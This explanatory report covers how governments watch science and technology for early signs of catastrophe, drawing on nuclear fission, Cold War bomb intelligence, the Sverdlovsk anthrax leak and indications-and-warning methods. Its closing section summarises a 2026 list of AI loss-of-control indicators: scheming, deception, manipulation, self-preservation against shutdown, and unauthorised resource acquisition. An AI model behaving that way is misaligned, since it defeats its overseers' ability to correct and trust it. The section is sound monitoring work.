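# How governments monitor science and technology for early signs of catastrophic risk

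## What are governments watching for?

Governments monitor science and technology partly to catch advances that could make a catastrophe more likely, or worse, while there is still time to respond. Analysts read papers and patents, follow money and purchases, keep in touch with researchers, and test AI systems directly. Most of what they look at is harmless or useful. The hard part is recognising the occasional result that changes how dangerous a whole field is. One such result was the discovery of nuclear fission, published in an ordinary scientific journal at the start of 1939.

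The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element only slightly more than half as heavy, among the products. Their paper came out on 6 January 1939, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology*. Five weeks later, *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939) explained that the barium was produced when the uranium nucleus split in two. The split released about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts for the most energetic chemical reactions. Meitner and Frisch's paper does not mention weapons or chain reactions.

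*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) recounts that physicists had by then talked about harnessing the energy of the atom for four decades. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea in 1933 as "moonshine" because experimenters could split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiment consumed far more energy than it released. Fission offered a way round this. A neutron starts it, and if the splitting nucleus releases further neutrons, those can split more nuclei in a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had conceived of such a reaction years earlier and had assigned a secret patent on it to the British Admiralty. In the last days of 1938, as the elements he thought might sustain the reaction were failing to do so, he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.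 A month later he cabled London to disregard the request. In a letter of 25 January 1939 (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *Nuclear Fission*), he told the banker Lewis Strauss that the discovery of fission might lead to large-scale energy production and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs".

### The basic terms

The Hahn and Strassmann paper was a *signal event*: an observable development that should change the estimated risk from a technology once people know of it. A *weak signal* is an early, ambiguous sign of change that could turn out to matter or to be noise. One appeared in August 1938, when Irène Joliot-Curie and a colleague in Paris found what looked like lanthanum, another mid-weight element, in bombarded uranium. On its own, this could have been a mistake. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a National Research Council study for American defence officials,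 observed that a weak signal typically grows stronger in combination with others, and the discovery of barium in Berlin strengthened the Paris result. Other weak signals turn out to be noise. Szilard had hoped that first beryllium and then indium could sustain a chain reaction, but neither could.

*Technology warning* is intelligence work that alerts decision-makers to a technical development that could threaten them. *Horizon scanning* is a broader, structured search for developments that nobody has yet put on a list. In techUK's *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), Britain's Government Office for Science describes it as tracking weak signals that could grow over time. The office draws those signals from desk research, other departments and outside experts.

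Both activities rely on *open-source intelligence*, meaning intelligence from publicly or commercially available information. In early 1939, physics journals were an extremely valuable open source, but a theoretical paper by Niels Bohr and John Wheeler that September was among the last on fission to be published openly.

*Lead time* is the interval between a usable warning and the moment when a response would come too late. It depends on the response as much as on the warning. Szilard wanted physicists to keep their neutron measurements out of print, and he had less than three months from his letter to Strauss to achieve this, because a Paris team had published its estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission in *Nature* by 22 April 1939. A government that wanted to have its own bomb before anyone else tested one had more than six years from the same letter.

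### Kinds of signal event

The neutron measurements of March and April 1939 are an example of the most familiar kind of early sign, a proof that something is possible. Such a proof can end years of argument within hours. When news of fission reached Berkeley, the theorist Robert Oppenheimer offered a proof that it could not happen. Within a few hours, he had seen the electrical pulses from splitting nuclei on a colleague's oscilloscope and was discussing power plants and bombs.

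A second kind of signal event is the removal of a known bottleneck that keeps a possible technology from being practical. Bohr told colleagues at Princeton in April 1939 that a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country", because only the rare isotope uranium-235, 0.7 percent of natural uranium, would work. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb needed a few kilograms of the isotope. Earlier estimates had run to tons. Badash and colleagues credit them with reviving a nearly abandoned British effort and inspiring a faltering American one. The calculation was arguably as important as the discovery of fission, but nobody could have found it in the journals, because Frisch and Peierls sent it to the British government as a memorandum.

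A fall in cost or required skill can matter without any scientific novelty. The National Research Council's 2010 committee pointed out that many technologies become disruptive merely by crossing a threshold of price or performance. The council's earlier report, *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), proposed a rough scale. A Level 1 technology is on sale to anyone and takes little sophistication to exploit. Level 2 needs an investment of between hundreds of dollars and a few hundred thousand. Level 3 needs millions to billions, which usually means a state. When a technology moves from Level 3 to Level 2, a large and mostly anonymous population gains the ability to misuse it. Parts of biology have moved this way. A panel that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, convened for a 2016 report judged that small companies and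 even hobby groups could do very advanced experiments and might produce hazardous agents.

A new actor changes the risk even when the technology does not advance. On 24 April 1939 two Hamburg chemists wrote to the German War Office about a possible uranium explosive. The physics advanced little over the next few months, but by that summer Kurt Diebner, an army physicist, had set up an independent office for nuclear research within Army Ordnance.

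The last sign is the move from research to production. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining reactor on 2 December 1942. By 1944 the United States was producing uranium-235 in Tennessee and had built large reactors in Washington State to make plutonium. Activity on that scale is harder to hide than a calculation, but by then most of the lead time has gone.

This trade between clarity and time runs through all official warning systems. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, used a scale with names from weather forecasting, which the National Research Council's 2005 committee adapted:

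| Stage | What has happened | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Futures | Analysts have identified a possible threat but have no positive signs of it | Analysts |
| Watch | Analysts monitor publications and communications for breakthroughs | Analysts |
| Warning | Observable signs indicate a prototype | Military leaders |
| Alert | A known adversary has a working capability | Military leaders |

The committee liked the scale because it avoids dated predictions, which are "almost invariably inaccurate", but it cautioned that few technologies would go through the stages in order. On a strict reading, the discovery of fission and the neutron result would each have merited a Watch. Military leaders would have heard nothing urgent until there was a prototype, which means December 1942 if a reactor counts and July 1945 if only a bomb does. That seems much too late for a weapon that could destroy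 a city, so the stage of development should not decide on its own who hears about a technology.

### Capability and intent

Analysts at Livermore have built the concept of strategic latency around the gap between capability (what someone could do with a technology) and intent (what they mean to do with it). *Strategic Latency and Warning* (Davis, Gac and Nacht, 2016) defines strategic latency as the inherent potential of science and technology to produce tools that can shift the balance of power. More generally, it is the potential of an available technology for decisive harmful use, if someone chooses to use it that way. *Strategic Latency* (Davis and Nacht, 2018) calls this potential "Janus-faced" and attributes it to most technologies. Its example is nuclear technology, which provides medical treatments and clean energy as well as the means to wage nuclear war.

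If nearly everything is latent, analysts cannot use latency to decide what to worry about. Davis and colleagues therefore conclude that warning of real threats "can only come from discovering actors" who intend harm. They argue that once analysts know what an adversary is trying to achieve, the range of technologies that would serve that purpose becomes small enough to handle. They also think that attention to novelty misleads. Their panel's examples of effective hostile technology were old or ordinary, so someone scanning journals for breakthroughs would have missed them all: improvised bombs, Scud missiles, the Islamic State's Toyota pickup trucks, and the dredging and landfill China used to build islands in the South China Sea.

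The argument is reasonable within its limits, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests largely on a workshop with six outside experts, whose working groups lacked specialist knowledge of the countries they assessed. The bigger problem is that the paper's definition of strategic surprise requires deliberate adversarial intent and explicitly excludes accidents and unintended consequences, which makes the claim that warning must start with adversaries close to a tautology.

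Accidents and reckless research could do as much damage as a deliberate attack. In 1903 Rutherford playfully suggested that the right detonator might set off a wave of atomic disintegration through all matter, and people came to associate him with the idea that "some fool in a laboratory" might blow up the universe. That fear was unfounded, but the general worry about dangerous research has persisted. At the Livermore workshop, the panel's biotechnology expert spoke of "hostile, illicit, or irresponsible" experimenters whose work could have very widespread consequences, a description that includes people who intend no harm. By 2018 Davis and Nacht acknowledged fears about the unintended consequences of genetic engineering and loss of control over AI, although they still organised their discussion of warning around foreign adversaries.

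An intelligence service that waits for evidence of hostile plans may also find that the capability is already in place. In the first days of January 1939, a search of every ministry in Europe would have found no officials planning a uranium bomb, because nobody yet had grounds to think one could work. Such plans followed within months of the discovery of nuclear fission. Intent can also change much faster than capability. President Roosevelt committed funds to a large bomb project in the autumn of 1941, but the separation of uranium-235 at Oak Ridge began only in 1944.

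Intent still matters. Fission frightened physicists in 1939 largely because they expected German physicists to see the same possibilities. Knowing who might use a technology, and for what, is a sensible way to rank dangers that analysts already understand. But it is a poor way to decide what to look at in the first place, and it hardly helps at all with accidents.

### Known paths and unknown ones

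Watching a known path to harm is a different job from searching for unknown ones. The National Research Council's 2010 committee separated two tasks that a monitoring system has to perform: identifying which fields are undergoing disruption or might be prone to it, and determining how far those fields have progressed. The horizon-scanning literature has matching terms, usually credited to Amanatidou (2012), *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning*. Exploratory scanning means searching many sources for the first signs of something new, and issue-centred scanning means starting from an issue already identified and looking for further signs that would confirm or refute it.

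In about four months, nuclear fission went from an unforeseen discovery to a danger governments could monitor. By late April 1939, the path to a bomb was clear enough in outline that an analyst could have listed what a project would need: uranium ore, a way to separate isotopes, and physicists who stopped publishing. Analysts turn such lists into indicators they can check. No such list was possible before January. Fermi's group in Rome had produced fission in 1934 without recognising it. Szilard was right about the chain reaction but chose the wrong element, so a government that took his advice in 1936 would have been watching the beryllium trade.

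The methods also fail in different ways. Lists of promising technologies are easy to make, as the National Research Council's 2005 committee noted. In 2001, an expert panel for the CIA placed gene therapy, wireless communications, image understanding, cloned organisms, microscopic machines and nanotechnology in its top tier for the years to 2015. That list covers most of the frontier of applied science, so it gives intelligence collectors very little guidance. Picking out the few "game-changers" is much harder, and the committee thought it even harder to foresee what an adversary might do by combining technologies from several disciplines. But it also warned that too much rigour could give analysts a new set of blinders and lead to "failures of imagination".

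Exploratory work can find developments that a search for known threats would miss, but it produces many false leads and has not been good at predicting extreme outcomes. The 2010 committee judged that existing forecasting methods generally could not predict the most beneficial or most catastrophic outcomes, and it urged forecasters to consider improbable developments that they usually ignore. Governments need both exploratory work and monitoring of known threats, and a government's success at one is weak evidence that it can do the other well.

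### Military surprise and general catastrophe

Most government monitoring programs grew out of an older and narrower concern that an enemy would use unexpected technology on the battlefield. The 2005 National Academies report is an example. Its sponsor, the Defense Intelligence Agency's Technology Warning Division, was responsible for warning about developments that "could undermine U.S. military preeminence". The committee's method therefore starts with the American military capabilities that matter most. Analysts then identify which technologies could threaten those capabilities in an adversary's hands, and assess how accessible and mature the technologies are and how badly they would hurt American forces. Harm to civilians is only a secondary assessment. The National Research Council explains in the report's opening chapter that the committee left out weapons of mass destruction at the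 division's request because they fell outside the division's responsibilities.

That division of labour was reasonable inside a defence bureaucracy, but it means that one of the most developed public accounts of technology warning sets aside the weapons most people would first associate with catastrophe.

Some advances, above all nuclear weapons, raise fears of both military surprise and a catastrophe that could strike everyone. These two fears can call for opposite responses. The remedy for military surprise is to take the lead, so the 2005 committee also raised, as a side question, which technologies the American military should exploit quickly to stay ahead. But a country's own lead may add to the danger of a catastrophe that could strike everyone. An engineered pathogen that escaped from a well-run laboratory in a friendly country would also endanger the country that funded the research.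 Monitoring for such an event has to cover domestic and allied laboratories, which an office set up to study foreign adversaries has little reason, and possibly no authority, to examine.

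## Have dangerous technologies been spotted early in the past?

Between 1940 and 1992, Soviet, British and American officials tried to find out whether other countries were secretly building weapons of mass destruction, with mixed results. A Soviet physicist correctly guessed that there was an American bomb project because articles had gone missing from the journals, but his government had already ignored better evidence. The British and Americans feared a German bomb that was never close to completion. Three weeks after the first Soviet bomb exploded, CIA analysts were still forecasting it for 1953. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew for about fifteen years before Western governments understood how big it was.

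### The missing papers

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov was a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Soviet air force. Two years earlier he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. When he looked through American journals, he found no new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the Americans had a secret project, the physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995, in a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. After failing to persuade his colleagues, Flyorov wrote to Stalin in April 1942. He warned that if the West got the bomb first, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Georgy Flerov*.

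He was right. Physicists had been publishing so much on fission that a sudden stop needed explaining. But Moscow had other sources. In the autumn of 1940, Soviet spies received their first instructions to collect material on British and American nuclear weapons work, according to *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* (Zhang, 2023), a study based on declassified Soviet documents. Between July and early October 1941, military intelligence and the secret police reported that Britain had set up a group to study uranium bombs. They also passed on British estimates of the bomb's power and critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction. By October 1941 Moscow had the Maud Report, in which a British government committee of physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, a British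 official and Soviet agent.

Moscow therefore had a detailed technical report about six months before Flyorov wrote his letter, and did nothing with it. Holloway gives two reasons in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science and History, 2018). The German army was advancing on Moscow, so a weapon that might exist in three years was not urgent. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected that the material might be a trap because it seemed too good. An intelligence officer had proposed that a commission of leading physicists examine the reports, but Beria shelved the idea. According to Zhang, Beria had a report for Stalin drafted in March 1942 but did not send it until 6 October.

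Secrecy made this worse, because Soviet spies had the Maud Report but could not judge it, and the physicists who could have judged it did not know it existed. From May 1942, Soviet military intelligence wrote to the Academy of Sciences to ask whether foreign work on nuclear weapons was real. The Academy answered that it had no information about nuclear physics abroad and thought military use during the war unlikely.

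Sergei Kaftanov, the wartime government's representative for science, obtained a captured German officer's notebook containing calculations about an atomic bomb and told Stalin about it. One of Flyorov's letters also reached Kaftanov, according to *Uchastie v atomnom proekte SSSR* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history of the Leningrad institute where Flyorov had worked. Nobody knows what became of the original letters, or whether Stalin read the one addressed to him. On 28 September 1942 Stalin's defence committee ordered the Academy to resume uranium research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible (*Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). The physicist Igor Kurchatov, soon to be the project's scientific leader, did not see the intelligence until the autumn. In his review of 27 November, he judged Soviet work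 to be behind in every respect.

Peierls thought it unclear whether Flyorov's letter would have made a difference by itself, and that seems right. It probably helped as a second opinion from someone who had never seen the spies' reports. More than a year earlier, in February 1941, the little-known Kharkov physicist V. A. Maslov had drawn a sound conclusion from open literature and urged the defence commissar to organise military work on uranium. He cited recent research papers, "most of them published abroad" (Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Leading Soviet scientists reviewed a related proposal from Kharkov and rejected it as impracticable, and the government took their advice, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel*.

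### The bomb Germany did not build

Peierls had unintentionally helped the Soviet physicists. Early in the war, after wondering whether he should, he published a method for calculating critical mass. Two of Flyorov's colleagues used it in 1941 to estimate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235.

Peierls also read German physics journals, which still reached Britain through neutral countries. One of them, *Physikalische Zeitschrift*, printed the lecture courses that German universities planned for each term, so he could see which physicists were still at their usual posts and which were missing. He later recalled in his memoirs that most were where he expected them to be, teaching their normal subjects. An all-out bomb project would presumably have taken more of them away from teaching.

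This was Flyorov's reasoning in reverse, and it was also roughly right. But continued publication can support different conclusions. In September 1943 Soviet intelligence sent home the 1942 volume of the same journal, which contained a series of articles on neutrons. According to Zhang, the volume showed that German nuclear theory deserved attention and that Germany had a reserve of excellent scientists. Peierls could have taken some comfort that the Germans were printing such work at all.

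Germany did have a wartime fission project. Army Ordnance took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin at the start of the war, and Werner Heisenberg, the country's most famous physicist, became its director in 1942. *Eine Waffenschmiede* (Walker 2014), a history of the institute's wartime research, concludes that Heisenberg and his colleagues clearly knew that their work on reactors and isotope separation could lead to a bomb. But the project never grew into an industrial effort. Early in 1942 the army decided that fission would not contribute significantly to the war and gave up control of the project. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked that year what resources the physicists needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided they were not serious. Holloway cites an estimate of about 1,000 people for the entire German effort. The Soviet project employed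 more than 600,000 by 1951, a large share in uranium mining and prospecting.

British intelligence had largely worked out by early 1944 that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb, but the Americans wanted proof. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies, with the physicist Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific head. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the team found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. Goudsmit concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. In April 1945 the mission reached Haigerloch, in south-west Germany, and found Heisenberg's last experimental reactor in a cave. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago had achieved more than two years earlier. According to *A Lecture on Bomb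 Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995), the Germans were still working towards one day and night, unaware that anyone had succeeded.

The fear of a German bomb lasted so long partly because the Allies had learned that a bomb was feasible and assumed that the German physicists who had discovered fission must have learned it too. Germany also had the visible ingredients: Czech uranium mines, more than 1,000 tons of uranium concentrate in occupied Belgium and a heavy-water plant in Norway. But according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, historians generally agree that Germany had no Manhattan Project because officials and scientists there thought nuclear weapons could not be ready in time for the war. The Allies could not have learned of this belief from photographs or shipping records.

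A lack of evidence also could not settle whether Germany had a bomb project, since a well-hidden one would have left little. Goudsmit recalled that some officials suspected the Strasbourg papers of being a plant, much as Beria had suspected the Maud Report. The Allies would waste some effort if they wrongly believed in a German bomb, but they might lose London if they wrongly dismissed one.

Some members of Alsos were still uneasy in March 1945. The astronomer Gerard Kuiper wrote that Germany might yet avoid defeat "if certain high explosives are developed in time". Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025) interprets this as fear of a nuclear weapon, but it argues for a more advanced German programme than most historians accept, and Kuiper may have meant something else. The belief that Germany was close to a bomb appeared even in the CIA's own journal, where *How the CIA Missed Stalin's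 Bomb* (Steury, 2005) says in passing that Heisenberg was "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him. He was not, and secret recordings of the German physicists interned at Farm Hall, an English country house, show that he at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima and was then very unclear about how much uranium a bomb required.

### The bomb that came early

With the Soviet Union, the Americans made the opposite mistake. The analysts responsible worked in the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates. Many were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section, and they expected to follow Soviet progress mainly through published papers. But there was almost nothing to read, because Soviet scientists had stopped discussing nuclear research openly during the war. By March 1948, CIA officers in the field were complaining that no useful scientific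 information of any kind was coming out.

This silence was like the one Flyorov had noticed, but much less informative. American physicists normally published their work, so a gap in their journals suggested secrecy, whereas Stalin's government routinely hid a great deal. A gap also cannot show how far a project has got, and the CIA needed to estimate when the Soviet project would succeed.

The analysts therefore based their forecasts on uranium supply. They assumed that Soviet engineers would follow the American timetable and that a shortage of rich ore would slow them down. The United States had a near-monopoly on high-grade ore, while some Soviet ore contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium. According to Steury, the office expected in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most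 probable. Steury observes that the projections became more precise but less accurate with more analysis.

There was good early evidence of Soviet work on uranium. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making 500 kilograms of distilled metallic calcium a day. Very pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of it leaving for a uranium works near Moscow. CIA calculations suggested that this much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

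In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts noted that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected this explanation because they thought known Soviet uranium reserves could not support them. They gave January 1950 as the earliest conceivable date for a single bomb, assuming as a worst case that Soviet work would go as fast as American work had. That date was only about four months too late. Over the next year, the office's central estimate became less accurate.

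The assumption about ore was understandable at first. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History that in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. It searched and in 1946 found very large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains of eastern Germany. The CIA's figures rested on pre-war geological surveys, made when hardly anyone had a reason to look for uranium, so the analysts underestimated how much there was. Steury suggests that, as scientists used to hard data, they may also have been uncomfortable with reports from secret sources. The Soviet bomb was also not a priority. None of the roughly 80 estimates that the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to it.

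The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Declassified documents collected by Burr (2009) show that the air force's detection office had written up its evidence of a Soviet explosion the day before, and that a panel of senior scientists sent the air force its own letter on the matter on the 20th. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, had told President Truman on 9 September about "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, according to Foreign Policy. His own analysts evidently did not know about the evidence of a Soviet test.

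The US Air Force detected the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, by collecting radioactive debris on paper filters. An atmospheric nuclear explosion throws this debris into the air, and the wind carries it across borders. On 3 September, a weather plane fitted with the filters flew from Japan to Alaska, and technicians with a Geiger counter found that the filters were radioactive. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. So the air force sent up more planes, while chemists separated the elements in the dust. Fission produces a mixture of radioactive isotopes that decay at different speeds, so their proportions show how long ago the explosion took place. Los Alamos estimated that its samples were at most a month old. Weather analysts traced the air back to a detonation between 27 and 29 August, and the chemistry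 pointed to a plutonium bomb.

Rainwater that the navy had been collecting in Alaska and Washington since April also supported the finding, as did debris that British planes caught north of Scotland. The British flew because the Americans had alerted them. Their next routine flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed the cloud.

The filters worked because a bomb produces fission debris no matter who builds it or how secretly, so nobody had to guess at Soviet ore reserves, factories or intentions. It also mattered that some officials had refused to rely on the forecast. Lewis Strauss, the banker Leo Szilard had written to about fission in 1939, was now an atomic energy commissioner, and he pressed for a detection system to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". The army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, assigned the job in September 1947. But an interim network wasn't operating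 routinely until the spring of 1949, so a test a year earlier might well have gone unnoticed.

Hillenkoetter told Congress that the estimate had been out by "a few months". This understated the error even when measured from the earliest date his analysts thought possible, and the date they called most probable was almost four years off. Better detection did not make the forecasts reliable. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* records that the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 shocked Washington again.

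### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Biological weapons leave no equivalent of the fission debris from a nuclear test until somebody uses them or releases them by accident. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons. It then expanded its programme, largely through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officials presented as civilian biotechnology.

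Soviet biologists published papers, but these were ambiguous evidence of a weapons programme. The country had natural reservoirs of plague and a long-established system of anti-plague institutes, so papers on dangerous bacteria had an obvious medical explanation. Papers on moving genes between organisms fitted a publicly announced drive to catch up in molecular biology. In 1984 the *Wall Street Journal* argued in a series, drawing on Soviet papers and the testimony of émigré scientists, that the Soviet Union was engineering new biological weapons, but sceptics could read the same papers as ordinary research.

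The best clue came from an accident in April 1979, when people in Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Reports reached the West through the émigré press, and American intelligence linked them to a military microbiology compound in the city. In March 1980 Washington asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Soviet doctors published an article in a medical journal that year to support the claim. People do catch anthrax from the meat of infected livestock, and when Soviet physicians presented their case to American audiences in 1988, several Western scientists found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson.

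The United States had also damaged its credibility in 1981 by accusing the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons, known as "yellow rain", for use in South-East Asia. Meselson and others argued that the yellow spots offered as evidence were bee droppings, and most scientists who followed the dispute came to agree. This made it easier to doubt other American accusations, including the correct one about Sverdlovsk.

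In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He told his debriefers that the supposedly civilian network was central to a huge weapons programme, and that its scientists had worked on plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Western agencies had long suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but they had not grasped the programme's scale or how much it relied on modern genetics. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership in 1990, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991.

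In May 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city in June, and local pathologists showed them tissue samples kept from the autopsies. The samples pointed to inhaled spores rather than infected meat. The team's 1994 paper in *Science* reported at least 66 deaths. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military compound, in the direction the wind blew on 2 April 1979, and livestock had died further out along the same line. Later in 1992, Ken Alibek, until recently Biopreparat's deputy head, came to the United States and described industrial-scale production of biological weapons, including smallpox. Some of his more dramatic claims remain unconfirmed, which is a common problem with defectors because the people who know most may be the hardest to check.

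The map of deaths would have been strong evidence in 1979, but foreign investigators could not get the victims' addresses. The disease had two possible causes, and the government was lying about which one was responsible.

### Which sources did the work

| Case | Strongest evidence | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Allied bomb, seen from Moscow | A stolen British report, October 1941 | Almost four years before Hiroshima, of which Moscow wasted about one |
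| German bomb, seen from London and Washington | Captured papers, November 1944 | None needed, since no bomb was coming |
| First Soviet bomb | Radioactive dust, September 1949 | None before the test |
| Soviet biological weapons | A defector, October 1989 | None before the programme was in place |

The open literature gave good grounds for suspicion in the first two cases, very little in the third, and a false medical explanation in the fourth. Most of the other evidence came from people with inside access or from physical samples. This gives some support to Davis and colleagues' argument that studying people can reveal more than tracking technologies. But no agency could have planned for Pasechnik, who defected when he chose to, some fifteen years late, and the air filters required no knowledge of any Soviet scientist.

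A late warning can still be useful. The dust collected in September 1949 came too late to warn of a Soviet test, but about two years before the Soviet Union had even a small arsenal. It had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The earliest of the four warnings was partly wasted because Beria delayed acting on it.

We can't judge from these stories how reliable any of the signs are. Historians remember the missing papers Flyorov noticed because a bomb followed. Scientists also stop publishing when a subject goes stale, when the money runs out or when a war sends them to work on radar, but historians rarely write about those gaps. Analysts who look for such gaps today need to know how often they mean nothing, and they can't learn that from the famous cases. Similarly, the Bitterfeld calcium stands out now because we know what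 it was for, while historians have mostly left out the reports that led nowhere.

The air force's alerts are a rare case in which somebody counted the false alarms. The first 111 alerts were false, and Alert 112 came from a bomb. A historian who had only the file on Alert 112 would think the system was almost never wrong. The false alarms were tolerable because an alert led to some flights and laboratory work rather than to war.

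Feared weapons that never appear are harder still to count, because most of these false alarms are forgotten. The German bomb is famous because of what the Allies built in response to it. In a chapter of the volume edited by Davis and Nacht, Wes Spain examines some of the others, including feared biological attacks, and argues that people and institutions often have incentives to exaggerate certain threats and ignore others. The four cases are also poor evidence about how easily a government would notice a dangerous project run by a dozen people, because all of them concern large state programmes, with buildings, supply trains and thousands of employees who might talk.

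## How is a list of warning signs drawn up, and how much should each sign count?

Georgy Flyorov noticed the gap in the American physics journals because he happened to look. During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts adopted a method that depended less on luck, called *indications and warning*. Analysts list in advance the signs they would expect before a feared event, then watch for them. Each sign, or *indicator*, must be specific enough for an analyst to say whether anyone has observed it. The early lists dealt with missile launches, troop deployments and build-ups of equipment.

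Cynthia Grabo wrote the classic account of the method. She worked for the US government's Watch Committee throughout its existence, from 1950 to 1975, and saw failures of warning about Korea, Hungary, Cuba and Czechoslovakia. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued her handbook as a classified document in 1972. *Anticipating Surprise*, a shortened and declassified version, began as a training manual and sets out the essential steps of the warning process.

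### Working back from the feared event

An analyst drawing up a list of warning signs for the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1946 would begin by naming the feared outcome precisely enough for people to agree later on whether it had happened. The analyst could use "a Soviet atomic explosion" rather than "Soviet nuclear progress," which is too vague.

Analysts then work back along each path to that outcome. One path to a bomb uses plutonium, which comes from reactors. Many reactors need uranium metal, which is why the calcium from Bitterfeld mattered. Another path uses uranium-235 and needs a separation plant. A list that covered only plutonium would give little warning of a state that took the uranium-235 path.

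The analyst then chooses indicators along each path. A good indicator is visible from outside, appears early, and appears much more often when the feared event is coming than when it isn't. Proactive Worldwide (2019), a commercial intelligence firm, ranks indicators partly by timeliness and gives its lowest score to signs that become available less than a week before the event, or during it. The calcium plant at Bitterfeld would have scored well, since an engineer reported on it more than two and a half years before the Soviet test.

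The list also needs signs that count against the danger. The American military's definition of an indicator covers information that an adversary may "adopt or reject a course of action". German physicists went on teaching their usual courses during the war, which was a sign of rejection.

Each indicator needs a threshold, because a small amount of calcium is not a warning sign. Bitterfeld produced far more calcium than the United States did, so its output would have exceeded almost any sensible threshold. Analysts should set the threshold before the data come in, because afterwards it is easy to find an innocent explanation for a high number.

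The next step, assigning collection, is to decide which office or source will check each indicator and how often. Without these assignments, a blank entry could mean either that the sign is absent or that nobody checked.

The last step is review. When the CIA's analysts explained away the calcium because of their belief about Soviet ore, a good reviewer would have asked whether that belief needed to change. Reviewers should also drop indicators that keep appearing without anything following, and add paths that nobody had considered.

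Working back from a catastrophe can bias estimates of how likely it is. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of the CIA's manual *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), explains that building a detailed scenario makes an event seem more probable because it becomes easier to imagine. CIA analysts who used such techniques usually came to take the unlikely scenario a little more seriously. Someone who has spent months tracing how a disaster could happen may misjudge its odds even if they are good at recognising its signs, so it helps to estimate the odds separately.

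### A list for losing control of AI

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published an attempt to apply the method to AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results.

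How much a warning sign should count depends heavily on the definition of the event it is meant to predict. A Senate bill of September 2025 would count a system behaving contrary to human instructions as such an event. Taken literally, that definition is met every day. An indicator that is useless for predicting an everyday event might be very informative about a rare one, or the reverse.

The think tank developed its list through four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts, along with interviews and two crisis exercises. It has seven indicators:

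- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing goals that the operator did not set while appearing to comply.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what the operator allowed.
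- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right during training.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour over the course of deployment.

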